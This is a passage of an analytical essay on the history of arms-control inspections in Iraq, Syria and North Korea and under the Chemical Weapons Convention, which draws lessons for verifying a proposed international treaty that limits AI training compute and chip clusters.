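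But Duelfer thought that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had already received a mixed message. Inspectors caught Iraq cheating in June and July, and the Security Council responded with another resolution rather than force. In Duelfer's words, the Council "could agree on demands but not on enforcement", so Saddam could keep testing how much it would tolerate.

In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. When they got in, the evidence was consistent with someone having removed material in the meantime. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country and increased its military activity near Kuwait. American, British and French aircraft bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq told UNSCOM it could resume flights. Iraq yielded in both cases, but a right of entry is of little use for finding paper files if the owner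 has three weeks to move them.

### What Iraq hid until 1995

In the spring of 1991 the Iraqi government decided to conceal important parts of its weapons programmes, including all its nuclear and biological work. Senior officials ran the operation with several intelligence and security services. They moved equipment, destroyed documents and watched the inspectors closely enough to learn where they were going next.

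The inspectors still uncovered much of what Iraq had hidden. They found several secret projects for enriching uranium and forced Iraq to add about 30,000 chemical munitions to its declarations. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of all the chemical weapons Iraq declared and the plants that made them. The IAEA supervised the demolition of nuclear factories with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space. It also removed Iraq's highly enriched research reactor fuel, which Iraq had planned to use in a single bomb under a crash programme begun in 1990.

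UNSCOM took much longer to uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq told the first biological inspection team in August 1991 that its research was purely defensive, and it disguised its main production plant as an animal feed factory. By July 1995 UNSCOM had enough evidence to make Iraq admit that it had run an offensive programme, but Iraq still denied having filled any weapons.

On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for hiding information and gave inspectors a large store of documents from a chicken farm. It then admitted filling weapons with biological agents, including, according to Black, at least 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs. The documents also led to new disclosures about VX, a nerve agent, and Iraq's nuclear weapon design. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the biological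 weapons plant in 1996, about five years after inspections began.

The inspectors had exposed the biological programme before Kamel fled, but without his defection they might not have learned for years that Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents. The disclosures proved that Iraq had been lying since 1991. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Duelfer's team concluded that the documents destroyed international confidence in anything Iraq declared afterwards. Iraq came to associate cooperation with more scrutiny and longer sanctions.

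### How the inspections broke down in 1998

UNSCOM now began investigating the concealment itself, which led it to the security services that protected Saddam. Duelfer thought a collision was unavoidable, because inspectors could not examine how these services hid weapons without also learning how they guarded the president. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a site filmed Iraqis burning documents and dumping ash into a river. The final breakdown took about a year:

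- In October 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave. The Council banned foreign travel by the Iraqi officials responsible, and Iraq expelled the Americans. Russia negotiated their return a week later.
- In January 1998 Iraq refused access to eight "presidential sites". The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad in February and agreed on special procedures for entering them.
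- During the summer, UNSCOM reported evidence that Iraq had put VX in missile warheads, contrary to its declarations. Iraq ended full cooperation in August.
- On 31 October Iraq stopped all dealings with UNSCOM, including monitoring. Four days later the chairman told the Council that he could no longer give any assurance of compliance, according to the UN's *Chronology of Main Events*.
- In December Iraq allowed a test period of inspections but did not fully cooperate. The inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for about four days.

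Inspectors had entered all eight presidential sites by April, according to the UN's chronology. They went in under separate procedures, with a special group headed by its own commissioner. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstated Annan's concession when it wrote that he had exempted the sites from inspection.

Iraq had less reason to yield than in 1991. In 1996 it had begun selling oil to buy civilian goods under the UN's oil-for-food programme. Duelfer estimated that Iraq's revenue from the programme and the corruption around it grew from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. The government could choose its trading partners, and it gave cheap oil to people who might help weaken the sanctions. In the UN Security Council, France and Russia increasingly supported Iraq's case against the United States and Britain.

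The veto protected Iraq from a united military response, but it also made cooperation less attractive. Duelfer wrote that by 1996 the United States clearly had a "lock" on lifting the sanctions. Iraq could therefore disarm and still remain under sanctions. If it refused inspections, it could expect limited air strikes while the sanctions continued to erode. The loss from defiance, *L* in the first condition for deterrence, was small enough to accept. Iraqi officials later said that if they had to live with sanctions, they preferred to do so without inspectors.

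The bombing did not restore the inspectors' access, and they stayed away for almost four years. As in Iran in 2025, military action left the outside world knowing less about the programme it was meant to stop.

### The charge of espionage

Iraq justified expelling American inspectors partly by accusing UNSCOM of spying for the United States. The charge had some basis. UNSCOM depended on national intelligence services for satellite images, tips from defectors and information about foreign suppliers. More than 30 governments gave it intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly.

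From 1996 UNSCOM also used listening equipment inside Iraq to detect attempts to move prohibited items before inspectors arrived. In the Carnegie Endowment papers, Ekeus acknowledged that supporting governments had made "some clumsy efforts" to use such arrangements for their own purposes. He said these efforts had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and produced nothing useful, though as its former chairman he had an interest in playing down the damage. In the same collection, Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist at Carnegie, thought UNSCOM eventually lost the Council's support because of its special relationship with Washington and its reported involvement in espionage.

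The Security Council took a year to agree on a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Three permanent members abstained from the December 1999 vote that created it. UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing staff from governments, so that they would answer only to the UN. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNMOVIC could not at first share classified information with intelligence agencies.

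These changes made the espionage charge less plausible, but they risked depriving UNMOVIC of intelligence and experience. Ekeus explained that intelligence agencies want to know whether their information was accurate so that they can judge their sources. Jessica Mathews, Carnegie's president, doubted that agencies would keep supplying intelligence without this feedback. She also worried that UNMOVIC would have to relearn what UNSCOM's experienced inspectors already knew. Ekeus wanted the head of intelligence to come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, whose agencies Washington trusted. That might have improved the flow of information, but it would have done little to reassure Iraq.

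Iraq rejected the new inspectors and at first faced no consequences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States became much more willing to use force and began assembling an army around Iraq. The prospect of invasion secured cooperation that four days of bombing in 1998 had not. Saddam agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, the Council adopted Resolution 1441 in November, and the inspectors returned that month. According to Arms Control Today, the Iraqi government told its military leaders to "cooperate completely". When UNMOVIC found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, Iraq began destroying those missiles.

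### What had really remained

After the invasion in March 2003, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the missing weapons. Senator Carl Levin said at a hearing that its roughly 1,750 people had visited 1,200 suspected sites over fifteen months (*The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, Senate Armed Services Committee, 2005). They found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles.

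The table compares Iraq's declarations of April 1991 with what inspectors later uncovered and what the survey group reported under Duelfer.

| Weapons | Iraq's first declaration | What inspectors uncovered | The survey group's findings in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No secret work | Several enrichment projects and a weapons plant | No evidence of a concerted effort to restart after 1991 |
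| Chemical | Some weapons and materials | About 30,000 more munitions, and VX | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991, but could have made mustard gas again within months |
| Biological | No programme | Anthrax and botulinum toxin, with bombs and warheads to carry them | Iraq apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and ended research in 1996 |
| Missiles | 53 long-range missiles | More than 80 others | No evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds, its old Soviet missiles |

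The inspection regime succeeded in disarming Iraq. Duelfer told senators that keeping weapons materials would have endangered Saddam's main goal of ending the sanctions. The inspections were also much more intrusive than Saddam had expected. The sanctions gave Saddam a reason to give up his weapons, while inspectors made it hard for him to hide them. The two effects are difficult to separate, and either alone would probably have achieved less.

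However, governments were not convinced that the inspections had worked. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iraq reported making 1,000 shells, firing 600 in its war with Iran and blowing up the other 400, but inspectors found the remains of only 310. The missing 90 might have disintegrated, a clerk might have miscounted, or the government might have hidden them. Inspectors could rule out hidden shells only with good records, and Iraq had destroyed many of its records too.

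Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had left some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. That doubt also kept the sanctions in place and gave the United States an argument for war. When UNSCOM ended its work in 1998, it still considered Iraq's missile, chemical and biological declarations incomplete.

The IAEA reached a clearer result, reporting in October 1997 that it had found no sign of any remaining capability to make significant amounts of weapons-usable nuclear material. Nuclear programmes are easier to rule out because they need large plants and thousands of specialists, while Duelfer estimated that a biological programme might need a couple of dozen experts. Yet American officials claimed in 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that turned out to be for ordinary rockets. Better inspection would probably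 not have persuaded officials who distrusted Iraq this much.

Supporters of the war replied that Saddam had only been waiting for sanctions to end. Duelfer's report gives them some support, since it concludes that he wanted to preserve the expertise to resume weapons production afterwards. But the Security Council's resolutions provided for monitoring to continue after sanctions ended. David Kay, who led the survey group before Duelfer, told Arms Control Today that monitoring would have detected a restarted nuclear programme or large-scale missile production, though not small-scale cheating with chemical or biological weapons.

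The survey group had trouble searching because looters had emptied many sites, an insurgency made travel dangerous, and scientists were afraid to talk. In most ways the group could gather less information than the UN's inspectors had. Duelfer could not rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad before the war, but he judged that no stocks remained in the country.

### The Carnegie plan for armed inspections

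In the summer of 2002, before Iraq readmitted inspectors, the Carnegie Endowment proposed an alternative to both invading Iraq and leaving it alone, which Mathews called "coercive inspections". The Security Council would create an Inspections Implementation Force to get UNMOVIC and the IAEA into any site at any time. If Iraq obstructed them, the United States or a coalition would overthrow its government.

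Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, outlined the force, with an armoured cavalry regiment on Jordan's border with Iraq, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. RFE/RL reported a total of about 30,000 troops. Aircraft would need to stop Iraqi forces from flying or driving in up to two-thirds of the country for as long as 24 hours. Boyd estimated that this would take two to three times as many aircraft and personnel as were then patrolling Iraq's no-fly zones.

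The inspectors' civilian chairman would have had unusual power. An inspection would have worked as follows:

1. The chairman picks the site and time without asking the Security Council or warning Iraq.
2. He decides whether troops should go along. Most visits would probably not need them, and interviews might go better without them.
3. If troops go, their commander decides how many and how to use them. He orders Iraqi forces in the area to stay on the ground and off the roads.
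4. The inspectors enter at once. Riot-control units deal with any crowd that gathers to block them.
5. If Iraqi forces break the ban on movement, the commander may attack them and the bases they came from. The breach also frees the United States to invade.

The chairman could also withdraw the inspectors and have aircraft destroy a site. Boyd expected the first phase, finding and destroying the weapons, to take less than two years, but he did not want a deadline because Iraq could wait for it to pass. Most of the troops would leave afterwards, with arrangements for a quick return.

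Carnegie's plan reached step 5 on the sovereignty scale, a standing force able to coerce a member state. Earlier plans for UN forces had left open how to coerce a great power. Carnegie's plan was for Iraq, an easier target because it was weakened and had already lost a war to many of the same armies. The plan would have reduced the action delay to hours and left most decisions to one official, so a divided Council could not have delayed an inspection.

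### The objections and the road to war

The plan acknowledged that it depended on a promise Saddam might not believe. The United States would have to agree not to invade as long as inspections were working, while still saying that it wanted a different government in Iraq. Mathews noted that Washington had taken this position towards Cuba for decades without invading. But if Saddam thought an invasion would come anyway, he would have a strong reason to keep whatever weapons he had.

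Boyd's design made the promise harder to believe. He wanted the force to be small and multinational enough not to look like an invasion army, yet able to become one quickly with reinforcements. No critical task could depend on the other countries, in case they refused to join an invasion. The commander would probably be American, and American aircraft and satellites would provide much of the intelligence. After the spying dispute, it would have been difficult to persuade Iraq that this was a UN operation.

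The rules also carried a risk of accidental war. An Iraqi unit that moved because it had missed an order could have released the United States from its pledge. A prudent government would not have invaded because one lorry had moved, but the Council would then have argued about which violations counted, much as it had in the 1990s.

The force also needed bases, and Patrick Clawson, another contributor, pointed out that Saddam might doubt whether neighbouring states would allow attacks from their territory. Cirincione thought Russia, China and France might accept force in support of inspections, if only to keep the United States from acting without the Security Council. He still expected them to resist force against Iraq as far as they could.

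The survey group's findings reveal a further weakness of armed inspections, which could not have been known when they were proposed. Troops could have forced open any building in Iraq, but most of the difficulty of proving that Iraq had disarmed would have remained, because troops could not have shown the inspectors weapons that no longer existed or restored records that Iraq had destroyed.

Governments adopted the threat but not the international force. In a follow-up report, the Carnegie Endowment said that Resolution 1441 and American policy contained the core of its approach, and Ekeus, at a Carnegie Endowment event, called the new inspections coercive. Iraq was by then opening its sites, so an armed escort would have had little to do. The troops that made Iraq cooperate were mainly American and under national command, and the United States remained free to invade. Council members that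 opposed the war wanted to extend the inspections, but the inspectors had less than four months, compared with the two years Boyd had allowed.

Duelfer thought the United States could not have kept such a large and expensive army around Iraq for long. The smaller force Carnegie proposed might have stayed longer, but its threat to overthrow Saddam still depended on bringing in a larger one. Boyd also planned to send most of the troops home once Iraq had disarmed and rely on their ability to return. Iraq had stopped cooperating in 1998, when a large force seemed unlikely to return.

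## Challenge and special inspections that states accept by treaty

Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, but the 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have agreed to admit them in peacetime. The treaty came into force in 1997 and bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, regularly inspects the sites that members declare. A member that suspects another of hiding something can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory.

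The IAEA can demand a similar visit, called a special inspection, when it finds discrepancies in a country's declarations. It demanded one in North Korea in 1993. So far, neither challenge inspections nor special inspections have got an inspector into a site that a government wanted to keep closed.

### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director general and its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request must identify the site, the rule that the accused may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. Under Article IX of the treaty, the Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No member has a veto,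 and the inspection goes ahead if at least eleven members do not vote to stop it.

The remaining deadlines are in an annex to the treaty, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most run from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Latest time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host country learns which site the team will inspect |
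| Hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Hour 24 | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and begins watching the exits itself |
| Hour 108 | The team gets access inside the requested perimeter |
| Hour 192 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host may draw a wider perimeter than the accuser asked for, but not a narrower one. If the two sides disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter stands, but the host must still give access to everything inside the original one. Meanwhile, the inspectors can search departing lorries and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so an employee could drive home with a vial or a computer disk.

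Inside the site, inspectors negotiate with the host over which places they see and what they do there, an arrangement the treaty calls managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether each banned substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is unrelated to the accusation.

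A host could therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is enough time to clean a laboratory but not to dismantle a factory. After the inspectors report, the Council decides by a two-thirds majority whether a violation took place and how to respond. The rules make an inspection hard to stop, but the Council can still fail to agree on a response.

### Search warrants and the Senate's conditions

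Private companies own many of the sites in the United States that inspectors might want to see, and the Fourth Amendment protects these companies against unreasonable searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches, but the country may not use those obligations to conceal a violation.

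The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions. One condition requires the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. For a routine inspection of a declared site, this is an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so a judge must find probable cause and the warrant must describe the place and what the inspectors are looking for. Another condition forbids sending samples from American sites to foreign laboratories.

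Suppose a foreign government accuses a chemical company in Ohio, and the company refuses to let the inspectors in. American officials have until hour 108 to persuade a judge to order access. Their evidence would have to come largely from the accuser, which may not want its intelligence disclosed in an American court. If the judge refuses, the United States must offer the inspectors other evidence, such as sales records or samples taken at the fence. The inspectors would report how much they had seen, and the Council would have to decide what to conclude from it.

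The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) into effect in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The CWC contains no such exception. A host may protect secrets inside a site but may not refuse the whole inspection, so a president who used this power would break the treaty while following American law. *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention* (1999), part of the American regulations, states that another member may request an inspection of "any facility or location" in a member's territory.

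On the sovereignty scale, the CWC reaches step 3 at the gate of a site, because the host cannot lawfully turn inspectors away. Inside the site, much of the inspection is closer to step 2, because the host can keep inspectors out of a particular room if it accounts for the room in some other way. States give up some sovereignty under the treaty, but far less than Iraq lost in 1991. The Senate's vote suggests that a great power will accept a right of entry if it keeps control over access to individual rooms, though the 1998 law suggests that it will also want a way to refuse an inspection.

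### Why nobody has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there is no sign of one since. An obvious occasion for a request arose in February 2026, when Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison, and blamed Russia. In March the five formally asked Russia for clarification under Article IX, a step short of an inspection. Russia answered eight days later, and France wrote to the Council again in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

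The threat of inspection alone may have kept members from building large secret plants. This is hard to disprove, but it does not explain why nobody requested an inspection when governments openly accused Syria and Russia of violations.

A better explanation for the Russian cases is that inspectors would probably find nothing. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, suggested in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* that an ordinary laboratory had made the epibatidine and could easily remove the traces before a team arrived. Russia could then present the result as proof of its innocence, and the accusers would have exposed some of their intelligence for nothing. They would also have to expect Russia to request an inspection of one of their own sites in return.

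Distrust of the inspectors has also helped deter requests for inspections. *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, an article in Arms Control Today, reported that John Bolton, who oversaw arms control in George W. Bush's State Department, called the OPCW "a very troubled organization" when asked why the United States had not requested an inspection. It also reported that the United States had some candidates for inspection in mind.

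Governments also have milder options than a challenge inspection. In Syria they relied on special missions under the director general's general authority, as the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) explains. The OPCW has run other missions outside the challenge procedure in Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. Such missions cause less diplomatic trouble but depend more on the host's cooperation. OPCW staff cannot order a challenge inspection themselves because only member states can start an investigation, as the director general reminded them in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

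A requested inspection might also run late. By May 2025, 51 members had not named an entry point for inspectors and 107 had not provided any information on radio frequencies for them to use, although the treaty required both. The milder options and the fear of finding nothing probably explain most of states' reluctance to request these inspections. Both would matter less if the target were a large factory, but nobody has tested the procedure on one.

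### Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs had killed more than a thousand people. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan to dismantle its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, denying Syria their use. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

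But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW staff eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. The attacks also continued. Sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, and chlorine killed about 43 in Douma a year later.

The Security Council said in 2013 that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its obligations, but each measure needed a new vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year Russia also vetoed attempts to extend the mandate of the joint UN and OPCW team that had been naming those responsible for attacks.

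The United States punished Syria without the Council. In 2017 it fired 59 missiles at an air base, and aircraft were taking off again within hours. In 2018 it joined Britain and France in firing more than 100 missiles at three sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW teams had visited Barzah twice and reported nothing suspicious, but Syria had postponed the first visit, citing security, which gave it about five weeks' notice, and the team did not see every area.

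A challenge inspection would have allowed a delay of five days at most, so Greengarden has a point about Barzah. But Syria could have cited security again, and the inspectors could not have forced their way in. Even a clear finding of guilt would have gone back to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The CWC's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021, after it missed a 90-day deadline to correct its declaration, but Bashar al-Assad's government ignored this too.

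Inspectors made much more progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave them documents and access, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have had some role in the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Even with the government's cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them.

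OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Russia still disputes the findings against Assad, and its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). For more than a decade the inspectors could show that Syria's account was wrong, but they reached many of the weapons only after the government changed.

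### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, the IAEA's inspectors themselves raised the alarm. The country had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated plutonium just once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. The inspectors checked this by wiping surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and analysing samples of its waste.

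Separated plutonium contains a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero each time. After *t* years, the share of plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

1 − 2^(−*t*/14.3),

or about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples would have given the same date. Instead they pointed to separate work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere. The samples could not show whether it was a few grams or several kilograms.

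American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold more waste, which might have settled the amount. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea's safeguards agreement provided for such inspections, and the agency's board could insist on one if it judged the matter urgent. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The dispute then moved quickly:

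- On 25 February the board gave North Korea a month to let the inspectors in.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.
- On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its agreement. China and Pakistan abstained, and the resolution contained no sanctions.
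- On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect.

The inspectors never entered the two sites. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the IAEA set aside the rods it needed to work out how much plutonium earlier fuel had produced. That October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal let it wait until construction of the first reactor was well advanced before accounting to the IAEA for its past nuclear activities. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

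Detection and judgement worked well here. The inspectors exposed the false declaration within a year, and the board referred the case less than two months after Blix's demand. But the threat behind the demand was weak, because China opposed sanctions and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. North Korea's refusal led to an offer of oil and reactors, so *L* in the first condition for deterrence may have been negative. The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, which was probably worth more than inspecting the waste. But the deal also showed other governments that refusing an inspection could improve their bargaining position.

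The NPT's withdrawal clause limits how much sovereignty a state gives up by joining. North Korea had agreed in advance to inspections it could not lawfully refuse, but the treaty let it end that obligation by withdrawing with three months' notice. An AI treaty with a similar clause would give a violator a lawful way to end inspections just as they became dangerous to it.

### What sixty years of inspections suggest for AI

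*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 and identifies three patterns that could matter for an AI treaty.

Treaties between two countries almost always have the parties inspect each other. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched its gate. Institutional inspectors account for 4.9% of the mechanisms in two-country treaties and 47.4% in treaties with more members. The analysis also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. All ten promises not to interfere with another country's satellites and other national means of surveillance come from two-country treaties.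 Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with many members should include such a promise, because governments will probably do some of the monitoring of chips and electricity themselves.

These figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether those provisions caught violators. They support the case for an international inspectorate if many countries join, but an agreement that depended mainly on the United States and China might well follow the two-country pattern.

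Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three problems with the comparison to AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. An inspector at the IAEA or OPCW earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures, whereas the CWC's procedures have largely lasted since 1997.

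The OPCW already faces the problem of civilian uses with chlorine, which is legal for treating water but banned as a weapon, so AI differs less from chemicals in this respect than it seems to. Managed access is harder to apply to AI. The CWC lets a host cover its computers and log them off, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expected that data-centre inspectors would probably need chips that record their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

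Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of challenge inspections to the need for one state to accuse another, especially when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation. This would spare governments the diplomatic strain of requesting one. It would also produce false alarms, and the treaty would have to define in advance how unusual the activity must be. But in North Korea, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded an inspection based on its own measurements, without a formal accusation from any state, and the government still kept the inspectors out.

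## An international inspectorate for AI chips

North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed that a right of entry is worth little when nobody will enforce it. An inspection treaty for AI would face the same problem with more powerful members. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They want states to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They think such AI could lead to human extinction, and that even the 10% risk many experts give would justify a halt, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for a halt.

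A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions have nearly the same technical rules but put very different people in charge.

### Which chips count

Both texts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and states could not recall the ones whose weights were public. The texts therefore forbid anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably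 predict a system's abilities before training it.

Inspectors cannot count operations from outside a building, so the treaty would also require governments to declare any group of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one group if they share a site, are connected by a fast network or work on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but a university laboratory or a start-up might.

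The threshold follows from how long an illegal training run would take. The draft assumes that an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, half its theoretical maximum. A run of *C* operations on *N* chips therefore takes

*t* = *C* ÷ (*N* × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
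|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips would need two years to reach the banned level, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical enough. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that the limit is 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder for inspectors to find. The book itself had called eight chips clearly safe.

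The limit of 10^24 is set low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so these times are not breakout times for superintelligence. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about four months, and nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence either.

### Gathering the chips

Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every covered cluster on their territory and bring it into a declared site. They would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require two weeks' notice and, in the November draft, the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

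Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and install monitoring equipment, while a company with a hundred chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could tell it to merge some.

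The proposal's schedule does not fit the 120-day deadline, because the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents is expected to take about two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so monitoring would cover most chips early. But many small owners would be in breach of the treaty for a long time, and inspectors would struggle to tell a careless laboratory from a secret project.

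Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the November draft, the treaty's council could also cap annual production so that no country built up a stock that would shorten its breakout time. Members would need permission to sell AI chips to outsiders, and the technical body would normally refuse it. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but it could hardly join as a state if China led the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT too, yet admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

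Gathering chips in a few places is also meant to make them easier to destroy if a member persisted in violating the treaty, according to the notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The November commentary uses "disable" instead of "destroy", though both texts permit military strikes on chips. But a government that expelled the inspectors would already have its best chips assembled, powered and connected. The planners of 1946 faced the same problem with atomic plants and responded by spreading them among countries. The AI treaty has no such rule, so the country with the most data centres would keep its lead if the treaty collapsed.

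### What inspectors would look for

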